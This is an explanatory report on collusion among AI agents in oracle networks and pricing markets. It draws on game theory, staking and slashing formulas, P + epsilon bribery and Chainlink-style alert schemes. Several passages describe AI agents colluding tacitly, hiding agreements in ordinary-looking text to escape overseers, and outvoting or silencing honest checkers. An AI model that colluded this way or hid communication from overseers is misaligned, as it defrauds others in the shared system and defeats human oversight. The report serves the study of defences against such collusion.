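# Collusion among AI agents in shared systems, and diversity and economic stakes as defences

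## What collusion among AI agents is and how an oracle network works

Collusion among AI agents is coordination that benefits the agents, or the people who run them, at the expense of the system they share or of others in it. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model or a learning algorithm, that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. For example, it may set a price, place a bid or answer a question without a person approving each step. Two or more interacting agents make up a multi-agent system. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) notes that the agents in such a system may hold private information, share a goal or have separate ones, and adapt as they go.

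One such system is an oracle network, a group of reporters who combine their answers to supply a blockchain program with a fact about the outside world. Reporters can make unusually large profits by coordinating, because the program automatically moves money based on whatever answer the group gives.

### Collusion, tacit collusion and shared error

Agents can agree without colluding. If every reporter gives the correct temperature in Berlin, their agreement harms nobody. Agreement becomes a problem when several agents give the same wrong answer, which can happen in different ways.

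In explicit collusion, the agents communicate. For example, two reporters who have bet that a bill will fail might message each other, agree to report that it failed, and collect on the bet. Experiments cited by Idowu and colleagues have shown that language-model agents can hide information in ordinary-looking text, so an overseer who reads the messages may still miss the agreement.

Tacit collusion needs no agreement or messages. Each agent only reacts to what the others do. In the usual example, one seller's pricing program raises its price, and a rival's program does the same because it has learned that undercutting starts a price war. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which learning programs came to charge more than competitive prices, although nobody had programmed them to collude.

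Shared error involves no coordination. For example, three reporters that run on the same language model all misread "before midnight" in the same way and answer wrongly. None of them gains from the error or is responding to the others. Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between three different models, where 0 means no linear relation between their errors and 1 means that they always fail together.

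These cases can look identical from the outside, but they need different remedies. Cutting off a communication channel may stop explicit collusion, but it won't affect tacit collusion. A fine can deter an agent that cheats for profit, but it is much less effective against a mistake the agent doesn't know it is making.

### Why a blockchain program needs an oracle

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, maintain together, each checking the entries for itself. Developers also store programs on it, called smart contracts. These can hold money and pay it out when a condition is met, so they are well suited to prediction markets, where people bet on events.

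Every node must run the program and reach the same result. If each node looked up the price of ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) for itself, one might check a second later than another and get a different number. Ethereum's developer guide *Oracles* gives the example of one node computing 3 and another 7 from the same contract, which would stop them agreeing on the ledger. An oracle avoids this by writing a single answer onto the ledger, where all nodes read the same stored value. The nodes must then trust whoever reports that answer, and because a single reporter can lie, be hacked or go offline, an oracle network uses several.

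### One round with seven reporters

A contract might pay holders of "yes" if a certain token trades above $101.50 at noon on Friday. The contract posts its question, the permitted sources and the rule for combining reports. Seven reporters independently look up the price, and each submits a number. Honest reports differ slightly because exchanges quote different prices. The oracle takes the median, the fourth of the seven numbers in order, as the official price.

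The choice of the median over the average matters a great deal. With an average, one liar is enough: if six reporters send $100 and the seventh sends $800, the average comes to $200. The median behaves like this:

| Who colludes | The seven reports, in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 99, 99, 100, **100**, 101, 101, 102 | $100 |
| Three, who report 500 | 99, 100, 101, **102**, 500, 500, 500 | $102 |
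| Three, who report 0 | 0, 0, 0, **99**, 100, 101, 102 | $99 |
| Four, who report 500 | 99, 100, 101, **500**, 500, 500, 500 | $500 |

With seven reports, three colluders can move the median only as far as the highest or lowest honest report. A fourth colluder would let them set it to any price. *DORA* (Chakka, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that if at most *f* reporters are dishonest, 2*f* + 1 reports keep the median within the range of honest values. A working network usually needs more members, because dishonest reporters may also stay silent and the others cannot tell silence from a slow connection. The conventional design has 3*f* + 1 nodes, which agree on 2*f* + 1 of their reports, so it needs ten nodes to tolerate three dishonest ones.

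Colluders can do damage even when their reports stay within the range of honest ones. In the table, three of them move the price from $100 to $102, and the contract pays "yes" when it should have paid "no". Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2014) called such nudging micro-cheating in *SchellingCoin*, an early design for an oracle of this type. Colluders can move the price further when honest reports are further apart, but for heavily traded assets those reports tend to be close together. Chakka and colleagues replayed 30 days of bitcoin prices from seven exchanges, a period that included the collapse of the exchange FTX. In 99% of rounds, a bare majority of reports were within $53 of one another, at an average price of about $19,605. A yes-or-no question has no intermediate values to nudge, so colluders need four of the seven reports to change the answer when the others are honest and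 agree.

These calculations assume that the seven accounts belong to seven separate parties. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants, and an attacker who controls four of the seven accounts needs no accomplices. Buterin's design had no defence against this and relied on some outside mechanism. Many networks now require a stake, meaning money or tokens that a participant deposits and can lose, or they weight participants by the tokens they hold, so that a thousand accounts with one token each have no more influence than one account with a thousand. AI agents make the problem more pressing, since anyone can copy an agent or alter it slightly at almost no cost.

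The oracle must then pay the reporters without having an independent source for the right answer. Buterin proposed paying everyone whose number fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the reports. The scheme relies on a focal point, or Schelling point (after the economist Thomas Schelling), which is an answer that people who cannot communicate are likely to pick because it stands out. In Buterin's example, two prisoners in separate rooms go free only if they choose the same number from a list of eight. Most people choose 100,000, the only round number on the list. On a question of fact, the truth should stand out in the same way, so a reporter who expects the others to tell the truth does best by telling it too.

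That reasoning is circular, as Buterin acknowledged. A reporter earns a reward by matching the others, whatever they report. The University of Oxford law faculty's blog (2026) also notes that in Kleros and UMA, two oracles in use, a participant who wants the largest reward should ask what the majority is likely to decide. As long as everyone expects honest reports, this is the same as asking what is true. But in the last row of the table, the false price fills most of the middle half, so most of the payments go to the colluders.

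A round may end with a chance to object. UMA, the oracle that the betting platform Polymarket uses for questions about real-world events, bases its whole process on that step.

### UMA's optimistic oracle

An optimistic oracle accepts an answer unless somebody challenges it. On Polymarket the process runs as follows.

1. A proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. A challenge period of two hours begins. If nobody objects, the answer stands, and the proposer recovers the bond and earns a reward.
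3. Anyone who disagrees can post a bond of the same size. A first dispute restarts the question with a new proposal. A second sends it to a vote.
4. People who have staked UMA's own token vote on the answer, and each vote weighs as much as the tokens behind it. An answer wins if it gathers 65% of all staked tokens; otherwise the vote rolls over to another round.
5. A disputer who turns out to be right receives half of the proposer's bond. Voters who backed the losing answer, or who did not vote, lose about 0.1% of their stake, and the majority voters receive it. This taking away of a stake as a penalty is slashing.

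Few questions get past step 2. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructed Polymarket's history from blockchain records and counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, about 1%. UMA says 99.8% of all its requests settle without a vote. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they cover different sets of questions and because a first dispute on Polymarket does not lead to a vote.

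UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* restricts proposals on many requests to addresses with at least five proposals and better than 95% accuracy over the previous six months, although Polymarket tells users that anyone can propose an answer. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of the link between UMA and Polymarket's newer contracts, describes the same propose-and-dispute model, with administrators who can change bonds, challenge periods and whitelists. The review assumes that these administrators are honest.

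In a market worth millions, a $750 bond alone would hardly deter a trader with $100,000 at stake on a false answer. But whoever successfully disputes the answer earns $375 from the bond, which gives people a reason to look for errors. The design therefore depends on somebody watching during those two hours, and on a sound vote if a dispute reaches that stage.

Voters in that final vote first commit and then reveal. Each voter has 24 hours to submit a hash, a short code that a computer derives from the vote and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the vote from the code. Without the random number, anyone could compute the codes for "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. Over the next 24 hours, the voters publish their votes and secret numbers, and anyone can recompute the codes to check that no one has changed their vote. The Ethereum Foundation's *On Anti-Pre-Revelation Games* (2015)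 explains that in an open ballot everyone gains by waiting to see the other answers, so the votes pile up at the last possible moment, and whoever assembles the last block of entries on the ledger more or less controls the outcome.

Secrecy protects against copying from voters who keep quiet, but it does little against voters who want to prove to each other how they voted. A voter can show a partner the vote and the secret number ahead of time, and the partner can check both against the code on the ledger. The voter can even lock up a large deposit that stays locked if the vote changes. UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* (2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that hidden votes also defeat bribery and collusion because nobody can verify how a voter voted until it is too late. The Ethereum Foundation post had described this workaround ten years earlier. Secrecy also doesn't prevent conversation.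 UMA's *FAQs* direct voters to public channels where they can argue over a dispute while the vote is open, which the prisoners in Buterin's example could not do.

Software can fill any of these roles. UMA allows bots to propose, dispute and vote, and encourages people to build them.

### The two proposed defences

The first proposal is diversity, meaning differences between the agents in the model they run on, the company that provides it, their learning algorithm, their goal, the information they see, and the person or firm that operates them. Agents that differ should find it harder to coordinate, because tacit collusion depends on each agent anticipating how the others will respond, and an agent's own copies ought to be the easiest to anticipate. They should also be less likely to make the same errors. Suppose each of three reporters is wrong on one question in ten. If their errors are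 independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of questions. If all three are wrong on the same questions, the majority is wrong on 10%, the same as a single reporter. The correlations that Kota measured fall between those extremes. The kind of difference also matters, because seven different models that read the same faulty price feed will all report the faulty price. *Oracles* similarly warns that nodes with a common source are no safer than a single reporter.

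Stakes, the other defence, should make cheating cost more than it earns. Oracle designers compare the cost of corruption, which is what an attacker must spend or lose to make the oracle report a falsehood, with the profit from corruption, which is what the attacker gains if the falsehood goes through. In UMA's vote, slashing adds little to that cost, since a voter with 10,000 tokens loses only about ten for a wrong vote. A vote counts as wrong if it goes against the majority, so a winning coalition keeps its stake while the honest minority is slashed. According to UMA, the real deterrent is that staked tokens stay locked for a week, so after a corrupt result their price should collapse before the attackers can sell. UMA sometimes describes the threshold for such an attack as 65% of all tokens, but the voting rule counts only staked tokens, so attackers need fewer if many holders do not stake.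 When agents share an error, a stake can only give each of them a reason to check its work.

Evidence on these defences comes from game theory, controlled experiments, design proposals and the record of systems in use. These sources do not all agree, so this report covers each in turn, starting with the predictions of game theory for agents that differ from one another.

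## What game theory says about collusion between unlike agents

Economists developed the theory of tacit collusion for firms that set prices, and its central puzzle is why the members of a cartel don't cheat on one another. The market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows how strong the temptation to cheat is. Four language models each sell one product, which costs 1.00 a unit to supply. At the competitive price of 1.33, each earns 0.08 a round. At 2.05, the monopoly price that maximises their joint profit, each earns 0.20. But if one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and the others each earn 0.08.

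Sellers that meet only once all have a reason to cut prices. So do sellers that know which round is the last. No punishment can follow the final round, so everyone cheats in it. Sellers then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Collusion therefore needs a game with no known end, and Lee told the models only that theirs would last an unknown number of rounds.

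### How the threat of a price war sustains collusion

The simplest threat that can hold a cartel together is the grim trigger strategy. A seller that follows it charges the collusive price until any seller undercuts that price, then charges the competitive price forever. The threat is believable because no seller can do better than charging the competitive price once the others charge it.

Whether the threat works depends on how much a seller cares about later rounds. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It is 0 for a seller that ignores the future and close to 1 for a very patient one. A profit that arrives every round, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … times its size, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). A seller can therefore compare two totals:

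- Collude forever: collusive profit / (1 − δ)
- Cheat now: deviation profit + δ × competitive profit / (1 − δ)

The deviation profit is what the cheat earns in the one round before the others react. Colluding is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit).

In Lee's market this threshold is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. A seller colludes if it values a dollar in the next round at 54 cents or more today. Equivalently, a seller that doesn't mind waiting would still collude if it expected a 46% chance of the market closing after each round.

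| Discount factor | Collude forever | Cheat now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 4.00 | 1.86 |

Under Lee's demand formula, cheating with a cut to about 1.60 earns roughly 0.355, slightly more than a cut to 1.50, and raises the threshold to 0.56.

Both figures are low by commercial standards. A firm that borrows at 10% a year and resets its prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9997, so impatience will rarely stop it from colluding. An AI agent's patience, however, depends on its instructions, and an operator may tell it to maximise only today's profit.

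Meeting the condition makes collusion possible but doesn't guarantee it. Always charging the competitive price is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are, and so is colluding at some price below 2.05. The formula doesn't explain how four sellers that never communicate would settle on one of these outcomes.

### When one seller is less patient

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, worked out how this condition changes when two sellers differ. In their model, both sellers have the same constant cost and face symmetrical demand. Each loses sales when its own price rises and gains a smaller number when its rival's price rises. Both play grim trigger over endless rounds, choosing either the collusive price or the competitive price in each round.

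Their first proposition is that the pair can sustain a given collusive price if and only if both sellers' discount factors reach the threshold in the formula above. The threshold rises with the collusive price, because undercutting a rival brings in more when the rival charges more.

In a made-up market that meets their assumptions, each seller sells 4 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, at a cost of 1 per unit. The competitive price is 2.00, at which each earns 2.00. The monopoly price is 2.50, at which each earns 2.25, and a seller that drops to 2.00 alone earns 2.50. The threshold discount factor is therefore 0.25 / 0.50, or 0.5. If one seller has a discount factor of 0.95 and the other 0.30, the impatient one would cheat in the first round. The patient one can foresee this, so it has no reason to start colluding at 2.50. The two could still sustain a price of 2.25,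 where the threshold is only 0.25. In this model, impatience lowers the price a pair can sustain, but it rules out collusion at every price only if a seller ignores the future completely.

Allowing only two prices makes collusion look slightly easier than it is. If a seller could choose any price, its most profitable cut would be from 2.50 to about 2.13, and the threshold would be 0.53.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience undermine collusion. Strictly speaking, collusion depends on the discount factor of the less patient seller, not on the difference between the two. Sellers with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.60 can still charge 2.50, while two sellers at 0.30 cannot.

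The result also depends on the sellers splitting the profit equally. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* (Obara and Zincenko, 2017) found that collusion can depend on the average discount factor instead. *Leader-Driven Collusion* (Ortner, 2026) uses a similar setting, in which firms sell identical goods, the lowest-priced firm takes the whole market, and firms that tie can divide it as they like. A firm that cheats there wins all the customers once and then earns nothing, so it stays loyal if its regular market share is at least 1 − δ, where δ is its discount factor. These minimum shares cannot add up to more than the whole market, so the average discount factor of *n* firms must be at least (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.75 for four. Two sellers with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.30 can therefore collude if the impatient one gets at least 70% of the sales and the patient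 one at least 5%. Agents that cannot communicate would struggle to arrange such a split, though a patient seller could move towards it by letting its rival charge a little less.

### When one seller cannot see the other's prices

The second proposition of Keppo and colleagues deals with unequal access to data. When one seller cheats, the other now detects it only with some probability. If the cheating is detected, both sellers learn of the detection and return permanently to the competitive price. Otherwise, collusion continues. The model has no false alarms.

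The condition for each seller becomes

δ ≥ gain from cheating / (gain from cheating + rival's chance of detecting it × loss per round in a price war).

In the made-up market, the gain and the loss are both 0.25 at a price of 2.50. The threshold is 0.50 if the rival always detects a cut, 0.67 if it detects half of them and 0.91 if it detects one in ten. If the rival never detects a cut, the threshold is 1, which no seller reaches. A seller that cannot see its rival's prices doesn't know when to start a price war, so its threat to start one doesn't deter the rival. The seller with better data therefore has the stronger motive to cheat, and in Keppo and colleagues' experiments with language models, that seller did undercut its rival.

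Sellers who can't see a rival's prices can usually infer something about them from their own sales. In the made-up market, a rival's cut from 2.50 to 2.00 reduces the other seller's sales from 1.5 units to 1.0. If demand is steady, the seller can infer the cut from that drop as reliably as from a price list. Price data matter more when sales also fluctuate for other reasons, because a seller may then mistake a slow week for an undercut. Under grim trigger, a single false alarm of this kind ends the collusion permanently. A model without false alarms therefore makes collusion look more stable than it would be in a noisy market.

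### Price leadership

In another line of theory, unequal firms can collude more easily if one sets the price and the others follow.

Firms can settle on a price without discussion if one raises its price and the others follow. Harrington's *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (2011) models firms that all know the others will at least match a price increase, but don't know who should lead or how high to go. They still reach a price above the competitive level, though below the best price that a cartel with a full understanding could sustain.

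*Collusion and leadership* (Mouraviev and Rey, 2011) shows that collusion is easier when a leader moves first, because the follower can punish the leader's price cut at once. *Price Leadership and Unequal Market Sharing* (Dijkstra, 2015) gives a simple version. Two sellers with no costs offer identical goods at whole-number prices from 3 to 12. The cheaper seller takes the whole market, and they share it if their prices are the same. If they choose prices at the same time and share equally, each earns 6 by colluding at 12, 11 by cheating and 1.5 in a price war. Both then need a discount factor of at least 0.53 to sustain collusion.

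Collusion is easier if one seller sets its price first. If this leader cuts its price, the follower sees the cut and undercuts it in the same round, so the leader gains nothing from cheating, however impatient it is. Only the follower needs a discount factor of at least 0.53. The pair with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.30, which could not collude when choosing simultaneously, can collude if the impatient seller leads. A larger market share lowers the follower's threshold further, to 0.23 if it has three quarters of the sales. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, confirms that leadership relaxes the conditions for collusion among firms that differ in patience. In Liu's model, the less patient firms start with the largest share of the market and gradually give it up to the more patient ones.

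When Dijkstra tested the theory on people, leadership did increase collusion if the sellers had equal market shares or the follower had the larger share. But contrary to the theory, pairs colluded less when the follower had the larger share than when the shares were equal. Dijkstra suggests that people may dislike large differences in pay. Miller, Sheu and Weinberg (2019) provide some evidence from a real industry in *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers*. They fitted a leadership model to US beer sales and estimated that leadership raised profits by 8.9% over competition.

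Leadership does not help collusion in every model. *Does cartel leadership facilitate collusion?* reports that when a cartel moves before its competitors in a repeated pricing game with differentiated products, collusion becomes harder to sustain. Mouraviev and Rey found that when firms' costs differ, the less efficient firm must lead, presumably because a high-cost follower could not profitably undercut a low-cost leader.

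### Who profits from leadership

Firms that follow a collusive price often earn more than the firms that keep it high. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) modelled a cartel that sets the price while the remaining firms take it as given. All the firms have the same costs, and each extra unit costs more to produce than the one before. The cartel must limit its output to keep the price high, while outsiders sell as much as they like at that price, so every outsider earns more than every member.

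In a four-firm version of their numerical example, each firm would earn 0.125 under competition. A cartel of three raises this to about 0.145 for each member and 0.169 for the outsider. If a member left to copy the outsider, the cartel would weaken so much that the departing firm would earn only 0.142. Each member is therefore better off staying, even though the outsider earns more.

This result comes from a single-period model with no price wars, and it doesn't hold for leadership in general. In *Collusive Price Leadership* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1990), a better-informed firm leads and earns more than its follower, which prefers to follow if its own information is poor enough. Lee cites this paper to support the view that leading is costly, but its result is the opposite. The leader also does well in Ortner's model. With seven firms and discount factors of 0.92 for the leader and 0.90 for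 the rest, the best arrangement for the leader eventually gives it 40% of the market and each of the others 10%.

### Predictions for mixed groups of AI agents

The two theories often give different predictions for the same mixture of agents.

| How the agents differ | Repeated game without a leader | Price leadership |
|---|---|---|
| One has a shorter time horizon | The sustainable price falls, unless that agent gets a larger share | Collusion can survive if the impatient agent leads |
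| One cannot see the other's prices | The better-informed agent undercuts | A follower that cannot see the leader's price cannot match it |
| One knows more about demand | No prediction | The less-informed agent may prefer to follow |
| They run on different models but have the same goal and data | No change in the condition | An agent inclined to charge more can pull the others up |

The last row matters most for the proposal to mix models from different providers. If seven companies supply seven models, but every operator tells its model to maximise long-run profit and gives it the same price history, the profits, discount factors and chances of detection are the same as for seven copies of one model. Using different models could still make it harder for the agents to find a common price or predict each other's reactions, as Lee points out, but the theory of Keppo and colleagues assumes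 that the sellers have already solved that problem. Their theory supports diversity of goals and information, but barely addresses diversity of models.

The prediction about leadership also depends on timing. The follower's instant response protects a leader only if the follower sees the leader's price before choosing its own. In the experiments of Keppo and colleagues and of Lee, language models set their prices simultaneously, so an agent that raised its price risked being undercut for at least one round. A leader in that setting can still show the others what price to aim for. Pricing software that reacts within minutes, in a market where rivals change prices once a day, is much closer to the follower in the theory.

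Experiments with language models give mixed evidence on whether differences between agents reduce collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that differences in patience and data lowered prices, but that a larger and a smaller model became leader and follower and colluded almost as strongly as two models of equal size. Lee found no significant overall difference between mixed and uniform markets.

### What the theory leaves out

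Nobody has shown that language models compute equilibria. Keppo and colleagues don't claim that theirs do, and they use the theory only to predict which way prices should move. A discount factor in a prompt is an instruction that a model may follow loosely. An agent might also keep its price high out of habit, or because its training data contain many warnings about price wars, without weighing a gain today against a loss tomorrow. Grim trigger cannot explain Lee's results, in which prices in many markets stayed well above the competitive level even though agents often failed to retaliate when a rival undercut them late in the game.

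An oracle vote differs from a pricing game in a more basic way, because there is a fact to report. In a market, cheating on the cartel pays immediately, so the members need the threat of later punishment to deter it. In a vote that rewards agreement with the majority, a member can lose by defecting. If five of seven reporters give the same false answer and one of them switches to the truth, the false answer still wins by four to three and the honest reporter loses its reward. Such a coalition can hold together in a single round, without patient members or the threat of a price war. A bare majority of four is more fragile, since one defector restores the true answer.

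Colluders who can't communicate will find it hard to get started, because the truth is the natural focal point. Some features of an oracle could help them. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so they don't need to agree on which lie to tell. On UMA, the proposer also moves first, much like a price leader. But a false report, unlike a high price, can be checked against the world, and an outsider who notices it can dispute it. How often outsiders do so depends on what they stand to gain and on what voters would lose by backing the lie.

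## What theory says about stakes, bribes and voting rules in oracles

An oracle is safe from an attacker who cares only about money as long as corrupting it costs more than the attacker would gain. *Chainlink 2.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2021), a plan for the oracle network Chainlink, advises users to judge an oracle by this comparison.

Both the profit from corrupting an oracle and the losses that would deter it are hard to measure. The profit is usually less than all the money in the contracts that read the oracle, because an attacker can rarely extract everything. But one false price can pay off in several contracts at once, and the attacker may also have placed bets elsewhere. The losses include everything a reporter would forfeit by lying, including its reputation. *A not-quite-cryptoeconomic decentralized oracle*, a proposal on Ethereum's research forum, relies on reputation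 instead of deposits. In the discussion of it, one reader argued that this changes little, because reporters would collude as soon as a false answer was worth more than they had invested in their reputation.

### How large a stake one agent needs

Suppose an agent can gain G by reporting falsely. With probability p somebody proves the report false, and the agent then loses its stake S and gets no gain. Otherwise it keeps G. Compared with honest reporting, lying earns on average

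(1 − p)G − pS.

Lying doesn't pay if this is negative, which requires

S > G(1 − p)/p.

The chance of detection matters a great deal. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, a design for an economy of AI agents on a blockchain, assume that it lies between 0.33 and 0.67 for subtle manipulation of meaning, where an output has the correct format but says something wrong. They did not measure this range. For a gain of $1,000, the required stakes are:

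| Chance of detection | Stake needed if a caught agent forfeits the gain | Stake needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | $490 | $1,490 |
| 0.33 | $2,030 | $3,030 |
| 0.05 | $19,000 | $20,000 |

The last column uses a stricter condition, S > G/p, for cases in which the agent has spent or moved the money before being caught. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for policing claims in supply chains, recommends this version as the conservative choice. The stricter condition also fits prediction markets better, since a smart contract that has paid out on a false answer usually cannot take the money back.

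A single stake has to deter cheating in many situations, some more tempting than others. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) defines a deterrence ratio for each situation, which is the temptation to cheat divided by how much cheating changes the result of the protocol's pass-or-fail checks. Cheating is hardest to deter where this ratio is highest. A stake that suits the average question can therefore be far too small for one that is both lucrative and hard to check.

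The formula also assumes that whoever controls the agent weighs gains against losses. Proposals such as *Breaking the Secret* (2026), which combines deposits with rewards for agents that report a collusion plan, rely on the same assumption. Experiments have begun to test it on language models.

### When the agents that check the work collude

If four agents tell one lie together and split the gain, each can win a quarter as much but still risks a whole stake. With a gain of $1,000 and a detection chance of 0.33, the stake needed to deter the lie is about $510 each, compared with $2,030 for an agent lying alone. *ECO/CPO-DAG* derives this result but warns against relying on it, because colluders can also keep quiet about each other's lies. If that lowers the chance of detection to 0.05, the required stake rises to $4,750 each.

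Ruan and Zhang include this effect in their condition. Three agents do the same task, and the system accepts an output if two of them agree on it. Each honest agent notices a subtle manipulation with probability 0.5. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, if all three are honest, and 0.75 if one colludes. It drops to zero if two collude, because they outvote the honest agent whatever it notices.

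Ruan and Zhang then assume that each agent is independently willing to collude with probability 0.12, which makes a coalition of two or three rare, at about 4%. Averaged over all the cases, the chance of detection is 0.805. Their condition is

stake > profit from cheating / (average chance of detection × share of the stake slashed).

AgentCity slashes only a third of an agent's stake for a fault, so each agent must deposit $376,259 for a $100,000 job where a cheat could steal the full amount.

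Similar models raise the required stake because they tend to miss the same manipulations. The stake rises to $471,458 if the three agents' judgements have a correlation of 0.5, and to $631,145 if they always judge alike. Kota measured correlations above 0.5 between all the different models tested, so even a mixed panel would probably need a stake closer to $471,458 than to the figure for independent agents. Using five agents instead of three lowers the stake to $324,293 if they judge independently, but the work costs 1.67 times as much.

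The average of 0.805 applies to an agent that doesn't know whether its partners will collude. Once two colluders have found each other, their chance of detection is zero, so no stake can deter them. Ruan and Zhang accept that stakes cannot deter undetectable attacks, but they apply the point to other kinds of attack, such as wasting computing resources. Their formula therefore covers the risk of drawing a bad panel but largely leaves out the case where a coalition already controls one.

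Stakes of this size could also reduce the diversity of operators. An honest agent gets its deposit back, but at an annual interest rate of 10%, locking up $376,259 for one day costs about $103. Ruan and Zhang warn that only well-funded operators may find this worthwhile. The stakes in their prototype are far smaller and deter only cheating that would earn less than about ten cents.

### The P + epsilon attack

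In the schemes discussed so far, somebody could establish that a report was false. Buterin's SchellingCoin (2014) has no such check and instead pays reporters for agreeing with one another. Buterin saw from the start that this invited collusion. A party with 49% of the votes could announce a false answer and draw in others who feared being left out. In theory, even a party with 1% could tip the vote by offering a tiny bribe. Buterin thought the 1% attack absurd in practice, because voters would struggle to coordinate on anything other than the truth.

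Ten months later, Andrew Miller found a stronger version, which Buterin (2015) described in *The P + epsilon Attack*. Suppose the true answer to a question is "no", and every voter who sides with the majority earns a reward P of $10. An attacker promises to pay, say, $11 (P plus a small amount, epsilon) to anyone who votes "yes", but only if "no" wins.

| | Vote "no" (true) | Vote "yes" (false) |
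|---|---|---|
| No bribe, and "no" wins | $10 | $0 |
| No bribe, and "yes" wins | $0 | $10 |
| Bribe on offer, and "no" wins | $10 | **$11** |
| Bribe on offer, and "yes" wins | $0 | $10 |

Without the bribe, a voter does best by matching the majority, but the bribe makes "yes" the better vote whichever side the voter expects to win. If everyone reasons this way, "yes" wins and the attacker owes nothing.

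The attacker must lock up $5,500 to make the promise believable, because at most 500 of the 1,001 voters can end up on the losing side. If the attack succeeds, the only costs are transaction fees and a few days' interest. An ordinary bribe of $11 to each of 501 voters would cost $5,511.

A smart contract can hold the deposit and pay out automatically, so voters don't have to trust the attacker. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents three similar bribery contracts that work. They target the nodes that maintain Ethereum's ledger rather than an oracle, but they show that such promises are technically possible.

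### Replies to the attack

Readers on the forum LessWrong soon pointed out a gap in the argument: if the other 1,000 voters split evenly, the last voter decides the result and earns $10 either way. That voter should tell the truth if the false result would do it any harm. DanielVarga (2015) worked through a similar game with 99 players in *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* and agreed that voting falsely is not always best. Buterin replied in the same thread that an exact tie is too unlikely to matter in a large group. But in a panel of three or seven AI agents, a tie among the others is quite likely.

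Voters could also exploit the attacker by each voting "yes" with a probability of 0.4. In a large group, the truth would almost certainly win, and the attacker would have to pay everyone who voted "yes". Buterin considered this defence and rejected it, because each voter would do better by always voting "yes" while the rest kept to the plan. Once enough voters did so, "yes" would win. DanielVarga noted that the plan works best among players who know that they are software copies of one another, since none of them can expect to deviate alone. A group of identical agents might therefore resist such a bribe better than a diverse one.

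Deposits raise the capital that an attacker needs. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc with a scheme in which the minority loses more of its deposit the closer the vote, up to the whole deposit in a near tie. If each voter deposits $100, the attacker must promise each voter more than $110 instead of more than $10, and lock up about $55,500 in total instead of $5,500. A successful attack still costs almost nothing, so the deposit requirement limits who can attempt one but doesn't further deter an attacker who has the capital.

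Failure, however, is expensive. Someone usually stands to lose what the attacker would gain, and that person can promise a larger payment for voting "no". *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, another post on Ethereum's research forum, analyses this contest. Only the losing bidder pays, and it may owe its full bribe to almost half the voters, so an attacker who doesn't know how rich the opposition is takes a serious risk. A commenter cited the takeover battle between Unocal and Mesa Petroleum as a case in which both sides made shareholders this type of offer. Counter-offers are a weaker defence when a false answer costs thousands of people a little each, since none of them has much reason to fund one.

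Kleros tested the attack on people in a pilot called Doges on Trial, where jurors decided whether submitted pictures showed a "doge", the dog from an internet meme. Attackers submitted pictures of cats and used smart contracts to guarantee P + epsilon bribes to jurors who voted "doge". Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* reports that where payment was certain, about a fifth of the 163 votes were for the bribed answer. In the largest round, the correct answer won by 98 votes to 24.

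Kleros suggested several reasons why the bribes failed. The jurors held only 49 addresses between them, and many wanted the project to succeed. Some said the bribes were too small. Others may not have thought the offer worth the effort of understanding, or may have feared a trapdoor in the attacker's contract. The last two reasons would probably protect a panel of AI agents less well, because a capable agent can work out the payoffs and read the contract's code with little effort.

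### Paying one watchdog: Chainlink 2.0

Breidenbach and colleagues proposed a staking scheme in which the bribe an attacker needs grows faster than the deposits. It works as follows:

1. Each node deposits the same amount and reports an answer. The majority's answer becomes the provisional result.
2. The nodes take turns, in a random order, to raise an alert if they think the result is false.
3. An alert sends the question to a second tier, a slower and more expensive panel, which gives the final answer.
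4. If the second tier finds the result false, every node that reported it loses its deposit. The first node to raise the alert receives all of this money.

Suppose there are n nodes, where n is odd, and each has a deposit of d. A false result needs at least (n + 1)/2 false reports, so a correct alert earns at least d(n + 1)/2, which is more than dn/2. An attacker must therefore offer each node more than dn/2 to stay silent. It must also bribe every node, because any node left out will raise the alert when its turn comes. The total bribe therefore exceeds n × dn/2, or dn²/2.

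With deposits of $1,000, the figures are:

| Nodes | Total deposits | Reward for a correct alert | Total bribe needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $7,000 | $4,000 | $28,000 |
| 31 | $31,000 | $16,000 | $496,000 |
| 101 | $101,000 | $51,000 | $5,151,000 |

According to the white paper, an attacker in an ordinary staking system would need only slightly more than the total deposits. One passage describes the larger sum as the price of bribing a majority of nodes. That cannot be right, because bribing four of the seven nodes would cost only $16,000 and leave three free to raise the alert.

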